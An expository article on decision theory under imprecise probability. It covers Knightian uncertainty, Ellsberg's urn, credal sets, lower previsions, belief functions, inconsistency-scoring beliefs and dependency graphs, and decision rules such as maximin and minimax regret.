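# Agents with sets of probability distributions: decision theory under imprecise probability and Knightian uncertainty

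## Why might one probability distribution not be enough?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. The standard version, Bayesianism, represents the agent's beliefs by a single probability distribution, which gives every event one number between 0 and 1 and obeys the laws of probability. Theories of imprecise probability represent them by a set of distributions instead. Statisticians, economists, engineers, philosophers and computer scientists work with such sets, though not always for the same reasons. In economics the idea goes back mainly to a 1921 book by Frank Knight and a 1961 article by Daniel Ellsberg.

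### Expected utility

A *state* is one way the world could be, in enough detail to settle everything that matters to the choice. An *outcome* is what the agent ends up with. An option assigns an outcome to each state: a ticket that pays $100 if a die lands on six assigns $100 to one state and nothing to the other five. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Under a distribution p, the expected utility of an option f is the average utility of its outcomes, with the probabilities of the states as weights:

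EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), where the sum runs over all states s.

If $100 has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0, the die ticket has expected utility 1/6. A *precise agent* is one whose beliefs are a single distribution. The standard advice is that such an agent should take an option with the highest expected utility.

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in 1954 inferred people's probabilities from their choices, so they did not have to assume that people carry such numbers in their heads. For example, someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine reveals that they think rain more likely. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility under one particular distribution. The claim that someone has a single distribution can therefore be tested against their choices. If sensible people make choices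 that no distribution fits, and stand by them on reflection, then the theory misdescribes those people and may also be a bad guide to how they should choose.

### Knight's distinction

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, argued that only hazards that cannot be turned into a predictable cost could explain profit. For example, some of a champagne maker's bottles burst, but the share that bursts is nearly constant, so the loss becomes a cost like labour and is passed on to buyers. Other chances can also be measured. We can calculate them for a perfect die, or estimate the chance of a fire by counting fires among many buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the decision is too unlike others for anyone to tabulate how often such decisions turn out well. Knight called the measurable cases "risk" and the unmeasurable ones "uncertainty".

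The modern term *Knightian uncertainty*, which economists also call ambiguity, covers any uncertainty for which the agent has no grounds to fix a single probability. Knight himself granted that in a single isolated case the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct. For example, a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls, and must bet, "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal." Yet a few pages later Knight wrote that action depends as much on a person's confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is. Westgren and Holmes (2021), in *Entrepreneurial Beliefs and Agency under Knightian Uncertainty*, note that scholars still argue over what he meant, partly because he did not separate the decision-maker's state of mind from the external situation.

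If the concession about the urn is right, an agent with a single probability distribution loses nothing in any one-off choice, and Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty belongs to the theory of insurance.

### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

Forty years later Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked people about urns and got answers that contradict Knight's guess. His best-known urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball at random. Ellsberg asked people to choose between the bets in the first two rows below, and then between those in the last two.

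| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer red to black, and also prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. In both cases they pick the bet whose odds they know. Write r, b and y for the probabilities of the three colours. An agent that maximises expected utility and has these preferences must satisfy

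r > b (red over black),

b + y > r + y, and so b > r (black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow).

No distribution does both. Changing the prize does not help, since each comparison depends only on which bet is likelier to win.

These choices violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, under which the size of a payment that two options share in some state should not affect the choice between them. The second pair of bets is the first pair with the payment on yellow raised from $0 to $100 for both bets, so anyone who prefers red in the first pair should prefer red-or-yellow in the second.

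Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by asking people hypothetical questions and giving them time to think. He cared less about how many people violated the axiom than about whether they changed their preferences on reflection. Some did, and the economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson never violated it. But a number of people who knew the axioms well kept their preferences even after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms, and Ellsberg reports that Savage was one of them.

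### Averaging over the unknown proportion

A Bayesian assigns a weight to each possible number of black balls, k, from 0 to 60. The probability of black, b, is then the weighted average of k/90. If the weights treat black and yellow alike, the average k is 30, so black and red each have probability 1/3 and the agent should be indifferent within each pair of bets. If the weights are lopsided, the agent should prefer both bets that include black when b is above 1/3, and both that include red when b is below it. No choice of weights produces the common pattern, so the Bayesian concludes that it is a mistake.

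The answer is coherent, and a coin toss strengthens it. Suppose you toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If black has chance λ, yellow has chance 2/3 − λ, and you win with chance ½λ + ½(2/3 − λ) = 1/3, whatever is in the urn. The same reasoning applies to a simpler problem in which people choose between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an urn of unknown mix, and can pick the winning colour. *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion* (2020) explains why the chance of winning is 50% from either urn, and reports that teaching people about the problem made them less averse to ambiguity but did not remove the aversion. Ellsberg's own questions did not let people choose the colour freely, so his subjects could not randomise their choice in this way.

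Averaging does not settle where the weights come from. One even-handed assumption gives all 61 values of k the same weight. Another is that someone tossed a coin to choose the colour of each of the 60 balls. Under both, the probability of drawing black is 1/3. But if a black ball is drawn and put back, the probability that the next ball is black rises to about 0.45 under the first assumption and only to about 0.34 under the second. Nothing in the description of the urn favours either assumption, yet a precise agent has to adopt one of them or some other.

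Averaging also discards information, because the choice between the bets depends on the average k and not on how widely the weights spread around it. A precise agent therefore bets on this urn exactly as it would on one with 30 balls of each colour. John Maynard Keynes called the missing quantity the *weight* of evidence. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, notes that Bayesian beliefs can reflect weight in other ways, such as how far they would shift after further observations, but that it remains irrelevant to choice. This is true of a one-off bet, but an agent that could buy a sample first would care about the spread. Ellsberg granted, for the sake of argument, that a person can always arrive at an average, but he saw no reason why their confidence in that average should not affect what they do.

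### Credal sets

The alternative is to stop at what the agent knows. It knows that red has probability 1/3 and that black and yellow share the remaining 2/3. The distributions that fit, in the order red, black, yellow, are

(1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), with λ anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

This is an example of a *credal set*, which is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents one agent's beliefs. This particular set forms a line segment. A precise agent is one whose credal set has a single member.

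Each distribution in the set gives an expected value for any quantity that depends on the state. The smallest of these values is the quantity's *lower expectation* and the largest is its *upper expectation*. For a bet that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, the lower and upper expectations are the event's lower and upper probabilities.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lower probability | Upper probability |
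|---|---|---|---|
| on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| on black | λ | 0 | 2/3 |
| on red or yellow | 1 − λ | 1/3 | 1 |
| on black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent that ranks bets by their lower probability has the common preferences, choosing red (1/3) over black (0) and black-or-yellow (2/3) over red-or-yellow (1/3). This amounts to comparing the bets' worst *expected* payoffs over the distributions that the agent's information leaves open. Comparing their worst payoffs would not separate them, because every bet in the table pays $0 at worst and $100 at best. Ranking by upper probability yields the opposite preferences, which Ellsberg also observed, though less often. These are two of several rules for choosing with a credal set.

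Lower probabilities do not add up as ordinary probabilities do. Black and yellow each have lower probability 0, but black-or-yellow has lower probability 2/3, because every distribution in the set gives the two colors a total of 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) warns for this reason against treating the intervals as the belief itself. The intervals show that black and yellow can each range from 0 to 2/3, but unlike the set, they leave out the fact that one probability falls as the other rises. The upper probability of an event is still 1 minus the lower probability of its negation, as the rows for black and for red-or-yellow show.

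### Why closed and convex?

A real urn with 60 black or yellow balls has only 61 possible compositions, so λ can only be 0, 1/90, 2/90 and so on up to 60/90. The credal set also includes the distributions for every value of λ in between, which makes it convex. A set is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of its members, and the reason for requiring this is that expected values are linear. If an option has expected value 2 under p and 6 under q, it has expected value 4 under the half-and-half mixture of p and q. The expected value under a mixture always lies between the lowest and highest expected values under the distributions being mixed, so adding all the mixtures changes no lower or upper expectation. In the urn example, the two end points of the segment are enough to determine every number in the table.

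*Closed* means that the set includes its boundary. If λ could get arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it, the probability of winning the bet on black would have a lower limit but no minimum. Adding the boundary supplies the minimum and again changes nothing else.

Many different sets of distributions give the same lower expectation to every quantity, but only one of them is both closed and convex. Under the convention that credal sets are closed and convex, an agent's lower expectations therefore determine its credal set, just as the set determines them.

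Requiring a set of distributions to be convex can force it to include some that you meant to exclude. Suppose you think that a coin lands heads with chance 0.2 or with chance 0.8, and that its tosses are independent in either case. A convex set that contains both distributions also contains their equal mixture. Under that mixture heads has probability 0.5, but two heads in a row have probability 0.34 instead of 0.25, so the tosses are not independent. Adding mixtures also matters for decision rules that depend on which options are best under some member of the set. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays 1 on heads, a bet that pays 1 on tails, and a sure 0.55. The sure payment is best under the mixture but under neither of the original distributions. Convexity makes no difference to rules that use only lower and upper expectations.

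### What the set is for

People who use credal sets do not agree on why one should, and the reason affects how large the set ought to be.

Many philosophers begin with cases where evidence is thin. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities* uses the example of whether it will snow in London on a New Year's Day some years away. You may think this unlikely, but likelier than snow at midsummer, without being able to defend any exact probability over nearby ones. James Joyce holds that beliefs should be no more precise than the evidence requires, so a credence of exactly 0.35 would be irrational here. Others permit imprecise beliefs but don't require them. On either view, the set of distributions represents the agent's belief itself, not guesses at an exact credence the agent secretly holds. If the agent had such a credence, one distribution in the set would fit their choices, but none fits the choices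 Ellsberg described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a behavioural test that distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being unable to compare them. Adding a penny to one option will lead you to choose it if you are indifferent, but may not settle the choice if you can't compare them.

Many economists argue that people avoid unknown odds and that a theory of choice should allow for this. How often people do so is less clear than textbook accounts suggest. Oechssler and Roomets reviewed 40 experimental studies of Ellsberg's problem in 2015 and, as *What I Disbelieve (2026)* reports, slightly more than half of the subjects showed ambiguity aversion. *What I Disbelieve* itself found only 6.4%, but it measured how strongly people disbelieved each outcome rather than which bets they chose. Ambiguity aversion also varies with the kind of bet. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann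 (2015), with more than 500 participants, found the usual aversion for gains of moderate likelihood, but indifference or even attraction to unknown odds when the bets involved losses or unlikely outcomes.

People also differ in how they treat unknown odds. Zimpelmann and colleagues sorted respondents in a population survey into four types, each 20–30% of the sample: one close to expected utility, one averse to unknown odds, one drawn to them, and one too erratic to classify. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, tested the full set of axioms and found choices as consistent with expected utility under uncertainty as under known odds, again with large differences between subjects. A single distribution therefore seems to describe many people well enough. Even people who show Ellsberg's pattern may have a single distribution rather than a set. Al-Najjar and Weinstein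 suggest that they are suspicious out of habit, because in ordinary life a stranger who offers you a bet usually knows something you don't.

If the set is used to explain behaviour, it also no longer represents belief alone. Suppose two agents have the same utilities and both rank options by lower expected utility. Hill reports that one is more averse to uncertainty than the other exactly when its set contains the other's. A large set may therefore mean poor evidence or a cautious temperament, and we cannot tell which from choices alone. Consider someone who knows only that an urn holds black and white balls, and whose set includes every possible mix. Under this rule, they would rather bet on drawing black from a second urn known to have one black ball in a hundred than from the first. Few people are that cautious, so either their sets are smaller than their ignorance would justify or they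 follow some other rule.

Another reason applies to agents that know their models are incomplete. Imagine that someone restocks the 60 black and yellow balls before every draw, by a rule you cannot guess. You could average over a hundred candidate rules, but the average would be only as good as the list, and the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume realizability, meaning that the true rule is on the list. A credal set lets you assert only what you trust, which is that the probability of red is one third on every draw. Unlike a set that represents limited evidence, this one may not narrow as you see more draws. Ten thousand draws from a fixed urn would shrink the range for the probability of black almost to a point, but the same number from the restocked urn would leave the range for the next draw at 0 to 2/3, unless you assume something about how one draw bears on another.

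## What mathematical objects can replace a single distribution?

Few people can write down a whole set of distributions directly. Most alternatives to a single distribution therefore start from something easier to state, such as bounds on a few probabilities or the prices at which one would bet. These alternatives can carry more or less information than a credal set. The main example here is a football team's next match, which ends in a win, a draw or a loss. A triple such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives the probabilities of these outcomes in that order.

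### Probability intervals

The simplest model gives each outcome a lower and an upper probability. Suppose a fan thinks that each of the three results has a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. The distributions that fit these bounds form a hexagonal credal set whose corners are the six orderings of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

The bounds are also betting prices. If a ticket pays 1 unit of utility when the team wins, the fan will buy it for up to 0.2, sell it for 0.5 or more, and do neither at prices in between. A precise agent has no such gap, because it buys below its probability for a win and sells above it.

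Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, requires the lower bounds to add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, since otherwise no distribution fits. Each bound must also be reachable. If the fan raised the upper bound for a loss to 0.7, no distribution within the bounds could reach it, because a win and a draw have a combined probability of at least 0.4, so the true upper bound would be 0.6.

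Bounds for larger events follow from the bounds for single outcomes. For "win or draw", the lower bounds for a win and a draw add up to 0.4, and 1 minus the upper bound for a loss is 0.5. The lower probability of "win or draw" is the larger of these, 0.5.

### Lower previsions

Bounds on probabilities may not determine the value of a bet that pays different amounts in different outcomes. The statistician Peter Walley therefore started from prices for *gambles* in a 1991 book. A gamble assigns a gain or loss in utility to each outcome. For example, league points define a gamble if we treat them as utility: 3 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss.

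An agent's *lower prevision* for a gamble f, written L(f), is the highest price it would pay for f (strictly, the supremum of such prices). Its *upper prevision* U(f) is the lowest price at which it would sell f. Selling f is equivalent to buying −f, so U(f) = −L(−f), and a theory of buying prices also covers selling prices. Walley's theory places two conditions on buying prices.

The agent must *avoid sure loss*. No combination of purchases at its stated prices may lose utility in every outcome. In symbols, for any gambles f₁, …, fₖ and any nonnegative amounts λ₁, …, λₖ,

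max over outcomes s of Σ λᵢ [fᵢ(s) − L(fᵢ)] ≥ 0.

Someone who would pay 0.4 for a ticket on each of the three results fails this test. They would spend 1.2 on three tickets, of which exactly one pays 1, and lose 0.2 however the match ends.

The agent's prices must also be *coherent*, which means that its purchases never commit it to a higher price for a gamble than the one it stated. Formally, for any further gamble f₀ and amount λ₀ ≥ 0,

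max over outcomes s of { Σ λᵢ [fᵢ(s) − L(fᵢ)] − λ₀ [f₀(s) − L(f₀)] } ≥ 0.

*Imprecise probabilities and belief functions* (Miranda, 2025) gives an example that fits the match. An agent would pay 0.1 for a ticket on a win, 0.2 for a draw, 0.3 for a loss, and 0.6 for a ticket on any two of the results. The agent avoids sure loss, because if win, draw and loss have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, each ticket's expected payoff is at least its price. But if the agent buys "win or draw" and "win or loss" for 1.2 in total, the two tickets together pay 2 after a win and 1 otherwise. Since 1 is guaranteed, the agent has in effect paid 0.2 for a ticket on a win, so its stated price of 0.1 was too low.

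Incoherence is a milder fault than sure loss. The agent in this example is not certain to lose, but it has overlooked something its other prices imply. The repair, which Walley called *natural extension*, raises each price by the least amount that restores coherence. Here it raises the price of a ticket on a win to 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged. Natural extension also supplies prices for gambles the agent never considered.

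If an agent has a price for every gamble, coherence reduces to three rules:

- L(f) is at least the smallest payoff of f.
- L(λf) = λL(f) for every λ > 0.
- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

For a precise agent, the last rule is an equation. An imprecise agent may pay more for two gambles together than the sum of what it would pay for each separately, because one can hedge the other. The fan would pay 0.2 for a win ticket and 0.2 for a draw ticket, but 0.5 for the pair.

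### Prices and credal sets are equivalent

Every price rules out some distributions. If an agent would pay 1.1 for the league points, it has in effect rejected every distribution under which their expected value is less than 1.1. Let M be the set of distributions that survive all of its prices:

M = { p : E_p(f) ≥ L(f) for every gamble f }.

With finitely many outcomes, the agent avoids sure loss exactly when M is nonempty, and it is coherent exactly when

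L(f) = the minimum of E_p(f) over all p in M, for every gamble f.

A coherent lower prevision is therefore the same thing as the lower expectation of a credal set, and the correspondence is one-to-one for closed convex sets. If a distribution q lies outside such a set, some flat boundary separates q from the set. That boundary corresponds to a gamble whose expected value is lower under q than under any member of the set, so the agent's price for the gamble rules out q. Two different closed convex sets thus imply different prices for at least one gamble.

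They need not disagree about the probability of any event. A second fan might hold a smaller credal set, a triangle inside the hexagon:

| Credal set | Corners (win, draw, loss) | Range for each result | Expected league points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | all six orderings of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Triangle | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.1 to 1.8 |

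Both fans have the same interval for each result. They also agree on every other event, because with three outcomes an event such as "win or draw" is the opposite of a loss. Yet the first fan would pay at most 0.9 for the league points and the second would pay 1.1. Someone who asks an agent only for probabilities cannot tell the two fans apart and will get the wrong price for some gambles.

The theory is less complete when there are infinitely many outcomes. Miranda notes that nobody has a satisfactory characterisation of convex sets of countably additive distributions, which are standard in probability theory. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) covers a broad class of infinite spaces using domain theory, a branch of mathematics that computer scientists use to represent partial information. The framework also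 covers incompletely described events.

### Sets of desirable gambles

One can go a step further back and ask only which gambles the agent would accept. A *set of desirable gambles* D is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- D contains every gamble that might gain and cannot lose.
- D contains no gamble that cannot gain.
- If f is in D, so is any positive multiple of f.
- If f and g are in D, so is f + g.

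D determines the agent's prices, since L(f) is the highest μ for which the agent would accept f − μ. But different sets of desirable gambles can give the same prices, so D contains more information than a credal set does.

The extra information concerns gambles on the borderline between acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose two people are certain that the team will win, so both have the distribution (1, 0, 0). A gamble that gains 1 on a draw and loses 1 on a loss has expected value 0 for both of them. One accepts it and the other prefers the reverse gamble. They give every gamble the same price, yet they disagree about what would happen if the team failed to win. Bayes' rule cannot recover this disagreement from (1, 0, 0), because conditioning on the team not winning would require dividing by zero.

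The last two conditions on D assume that the agent values gains and losses additively. This may be reasonable for small stakes if payoffs are measured in utility, but it is harder to defend if they are in money. A person could sensibly accept either of two bets alone but refuse to take both because they can't afford to lose twice. Credal sets do not depend on this assumption, but interpreting their lower expectations as prices does.

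### Belief functions

Another approach keeps one number per event but gives up additivity. A *capacity* assigns 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain event, and never a lower value to an event than to any part of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains, the lower probabilities from any set of distributions form a superadditive capacity, meaning that the value of the union of two incompatible events is at least the sum of their separate values.

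*Belief functions*, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, are capacities with a particular structure. Instead of dividing a total probability of 1 among outcomes, one divides it among sets of outcomes. The share m(B) is the part of the evidence that points to B without favouring anything inside it. Two numbers then describe each event A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all B contained in A,

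Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over all B that overlap with A.

The *belief* in A, Bel(A), is the total evidence that guarantees A, and its *plausibility*, Pl(A), is the total evidence compatible with A. In betting terms, Bel(A) is a buying price for a ticket on A and Pl(A) is a selling price. In Ellsberg's urn, {red} has mass 1/3 and {black, yellow} has mass 2/3, so black has belief 0 and plausibility 2/3. These are also its lower and upper probabilities from the credal set.

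Masses on sets arise whenever an instrument cannot tell some outcomes apart. Quaeghebeur describes a cheap blood test that cannot distinguish group A from group B. Of eight people tested, five are A or B, one is AB and two are O. The set {A, B} gets a mass of 5/8, but how those five people divide between the two groups is unknown. Two treatments whose effectiveness depends on blood group have the same range of expected effectiveness, from 0.425 to 0.4875, but the first is better if all five people are B, and the second is better if all five are A.

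Belief functions are easy to compute with, but they cannot represent every credal set. The fan's intervals of 0.2 to 0.5 form a belief function, with mass 0.2 on each result, 0.1 on each pair and 0.1 on all three. If the fan narrows the intervals to between 0.2 and 0.4, each pair has lower probability 0.6 and so must have mass 0.2. The masses on the single results and the pairs then total 1.2, which would leave −0.2 for the set of all three, and masses cannot be negative.

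### What convex sets cannot express

Credal sets cannot express independence reliably, because mixing two distributions can make independent events dependent, as in the biased coin example. If an agent knows the probability of each independent event, this problem does not arise, because only one joint distribution is possible. It arises when the agent is sure that two matches are independent but unsure of the odds in both. The natural set to use then contains every product of a distribution for the first match with a distribution for the second. Quaeghebeur points out that this set is not convex even if the sets for the separate matches are.

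Even if the agent kept the non-convex set, its buying and selling prices would not reveal its belief in independence, because adding the mixtures changes no lower or upper expectation. Walley's theory has a substitute for independence that is defined in terms of prices. The second match is *epistemically irrelevant* to the first if learning its result would leave the agent's prices for gambles on the first unchanged. This relation is weaker than ordinary independence and can hold in only one direction.

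A credal set also cannot show that one member fits the evidence better than another, because a distribution is either in the set or not. If an agent's sources contradict each other, no distribution satisfies them all, so the set is empty whether the conflict is slight or severe.

### Scoring every distribution

David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed a more general object in July 2026. A *belief* in this sense is a function that scores every possible distribution μ from 0 to infinity by how inconsistent it is with what the agent believes. A score of 0 means no conflict, and an infinite score rules μ out.

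Dalrymple requires the function to be *lower semicontinuous*, which means that if a sequence of distributions all score at most c and approach a limit, the limit must also score at most c. This condition is the counterpart of closedness for credal sets. With finitely many outcomes, lower semicontinuity guarantees that some distribution attains the lowest score.

An agent with several beliefs adds up their scores. Familiar kinds of belief can be written as scores as follows, where D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)) is the *relative entropy*, which measures how far p departs from q and equals 0 only when they are identical.

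| Belief | Score of a distribution μ |
|---|---|
| Credal set C | 0 if μ is in C, otherwise infinite |
| Prior π over states | D(μ‖π), applied to μ's probabilities for the states |
| Likelihood ℓ(e given s) | average over states s, weighted by μ, of D(μ(· given s) ‖ ℓ(· given s)) |
| Observation of e | 0 if μ gives e probability 1, otherwise infinite |

Adding two credal sets leaves a score of 0 only for distributions that belong to both, so addition works like intersection. Adding a prior, a likelihood and an observation reproduces Bayes' rule. Suppose the prior for the match is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and you then hear a cheer from the stadium, which you would hear with probability 0.8 after a win, 0.4 after a draw and 0.1 after a loss. The cheer has total probability 0.54. Any distribution μ that is compatible with having heard it gets the score

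D(μ ‖ posterior) − log 0.54,

where the posterior is Bayes' usual answer, about (0.74, 0.22, 0.04). The posterior has the lowest score, which is −log 0.54, or about 0.62 with natural logarithms.

Ordinary Bayesian updating drops that constant. If the cheer had been a hundred times less likely after every result, the posterior would be the same but the lowest score would be 5.2. Dalrymple connects this to a criticism by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, that a posterior does not show how badly the model as a whole fits the data. The constant alone is not enough to judge the fit, because one also needs to know what score to expect. A hundred tosses of a fair coin, for example, produce a score of about 69 even under the correct model, because any particular sequence is improbable.

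Scores can also express independence. One function assigns 0 to every distribution under which two events are independent and infinity to every other distribution. This function is lower semicontinuous, and the definition does not require the zero-score distributions to form a convex set. *alexmennen's shortform*, by a forum user, makes a related proposal for "fuzzy beliefs", which give each distribution a degree of acceptance between 0 and 1. The proposal requires this function to be concave, so a mixture of two fully acceptable distributions must also be fully acceptable, which brings back the difficulty with independence.

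An agent that adds beliefs has to know which of them share a source, because stating the same prior twice doubles its score, as if two independent sources had supplied it. In the stadium example, the cheer would then raise the probability of a win to only 0.64 instead of 0.74. Intersection does not have this problem, because stating the same credal set twice changes nothing.

### Probabilistic dependency graphs

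A function on the space of all distributions takes a lot of information to specify. Dalrymple's idea of scoring inconsistency comes from earlier work by Oliver Richardson, whose models build functions of this kind from small pieces. In *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, Richardson and Halpern (2020) draw variables as nodes and give each arrow between them a conditional distribution and a weight for how much the modeller trusts it. These conditional distributions may contradict each other, unlike those in a Bayesian network, the standard graphical model.

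Their example is a traveller who is 95% sure that guns are illegal in a district and, after talking to some locals, 10% sure that the law prohibits "floomps". Later she becomes 92% confident that a floomp is a gun, so the law is very probably the same for both. These beliefs conflict, because if floomps are prohibited with probability 0.1, the new belief implies that guns are illegal with probability 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08, or about 0.16, rather than 0.95. With a Bayesian network, the traveller would have to discard something at once. In a dependency graph she adds an arrow, and can delete it if she looks up the law and finds she misunderstood the word.

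The graph scores a joint distribution μ by adding up its conflicts with the arrows. For an arrow a from S to T with conditional distribution P_a and weight β_a, Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, write the total as

Σ β_a · D( μ(T, S) ‖ P_a(T given S) · μ(S) ).

When the traveller's three beliefs are weighted equally, the best score any distribution achieves is about 1.02. The distribution with that score assigns probability 0.66 to guns being illegal and 0.37 to floomps being illegal. A credal set would be empty here, so it would neither measure the conflict nor provide a compromise.

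An optional second term penalises dependencies that the graph does not account for. If two variables have no arrow between them and each has an arrow carrying its unconditional distribution, this term is the mutual information between them, which is zero exactly when they are independent. Including it can make the overall score non-convex.

Richardson replied to Dalrymple that dependency graphs deserved more credit. People already complain that a joint distribution over many variables is too much to specify, and a function over all such distributions requires far more choices, with less guidance on how to make them. Richardson challenged Dalrymple to name a situation that a dependency graph could not model well. Dalrymple offered stochastic partial differential equations, in which a quantity varies randomly at every point of space and time, whereas a dependency graph has finitely many variables.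 Richardson liked the answer but thought an extension of the graphs might cover it.

Dalrymple largely agreed about how to write beliefs down, and called the graphs the best notation published so far. The functions were meant as a common form into which one could translate beliefs from many notations, including graphs. Another participant argued that the general approach therefore can't be more burdensome, since anyone who finds graphs easier can still use them. Richardson answered that extra freedom is itself a burden when it leaves the modeller more decisions to make.

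Building the function from pieces can also explain where it came from. Samiei and colleagues describe a graph that contains an image classifier, an image and its label. The graph's inconsistency is −log p(label given image), the standard loss for training a classifier. Changing the classifier to reduce this inconsistency is ordinary training, changing the label is prediction, and changing the image produces an adversarial example, an input altered to get a chosen answer. Finding the lowest score is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every graph, but it is tractable for graphs with sparse enough connections.

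Richardson's better argument is that storing the graph helps an agent revise its beliefs. One graph might contain the probability of X and the probability of Y given X, and another the probability of Y and the probability of X given Y. If the numbers match and the weights are equal, both graphs yield the same function. If an agent with the first graph learns that the source of its belief about Y given X was unreliable, it can delete that arrow and keep the rest, whereas an agent that stored only the function cannot tell which part to remove.

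## How can an agent choose when its distributions disagree?

A credal set gives each option a range of expected utilities. When the ranges overlap, "maximise expected utility" no longer determines the choice, and decision theorists have proposed several rules to replace it. The following example shows how most of them differ. A bent coin lands heads with probability p, and the agent knows only that p is between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent must choose one of four options, with payoffs in utility.

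| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10p | 3 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) | 3 | 7 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| D | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

C pays more than D however the coin lands, so any sensible rule should reject D. Every rule below does.

### Rules that rank the options

As before, L(f) and U(f) are the lower and upper expectations of an option f, and E_p(f) is its expected utility under p.

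*Maximin expected utility* picks the option with the highest L(f). Here that is C, since L(C) is 4.5 and L(A) and L(B) are both 3. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, describes the rule as the best an agent can do in a game against nature if nature picks the distribution worst for the agent. If the agent had no information about the coin, p could be anything from 0 to 1, and the rule would compare only the options' worst payoffs.

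*Maximax* picks the option with the highest U(f), which is A or B.

The *Hurwicz rule* mixes the two. It picks the option with the highest

αL(f) + (1 − α)U(f),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst case. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) sets out, maximin and maximax are its two extremes. Option A scores 3α + 7(1 − α) = 7 − 4α, and so does B, while C scores 4.5 for every α. The agent therefore takes A or B if α is below 0.625 and C if α is above it. Nothing in the credal set fixes α, which expresses how cautious the agent is.

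*Minimax expected regret* looks at what the agent could have had instead. The regret of f in a state s is the best payoff available in s minus f(s). The rule picks the option with the smallest value of

max over p of Σ p(s) · [max over g of g(s) − f(s)].

The best payoff is 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A has regret 0 after heads and 10 after tails, so its expected regret can be as high as 7, as can B's. C has regret 5.5 and D has 7.5, so the rule picks C. The rule always agrees with maximin when the best payoff is the same in every state, as it is here.

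*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives an example in which the two rules disagree. A robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs and breaks either one or ten of them. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can carry on, go back for new cupcakes, or take the time to open the box and count the broken ones.

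| Action | Payoff, 1 broken | Payoff, 10 broken | Regret, 1 broken | Regret, 10 broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry on | 10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

The robot's credal set ranges from certainty of one broken cake to certainty of ten. Under maximin, the robot should go back, because that guarantees 0 and the other actions could lose thousands. Under minimax regret, it should check, because checking is never more than 4,999 worse than the best action.

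If the robot also has a fourth action that gains or loses 20,000, twice as much as carrying on, the rule rejects it because its regret can reach 20,000. But the new action raises the best possible payoff with one broken cake, which raises the worst regret of checking to 14,999. Carrying on now has the lowest worst regret, 10,000, so adding an action the robot will not take has changed which of the others it prefers. This change is hard to defend if the robot cares only about what it ends up with. Maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz rule avoid it, because they score each option by its own payoffs.

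*Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) instead compares f with its best rival under the same distribution, so the worst regret is the maximum of E_p(g − f) over all g and p. This measures regret against someone who knows the coin's bias but not how it will land. In the main example, A and B then have a worst regret of 4, C has 2.5 and D has 4.5, so the choice is still C. The two versions would disagree if p ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 and C paid 3.5. Halpern and Leung's version would then pick C (6.5 against 7 for A), and the other would pick A (4 against 4.5 for C).

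### Weighting the distributions

Because a credal set cannot show which of its members fit the evidence best, Halpern and Leung give each distribution p a weight w_p between 0 and 1, with at least one distribution at 1. Their rule, *minimax weighted expected regret*, picks the option with the smallest value of

max over p of w_p · (expected regret of f under p).

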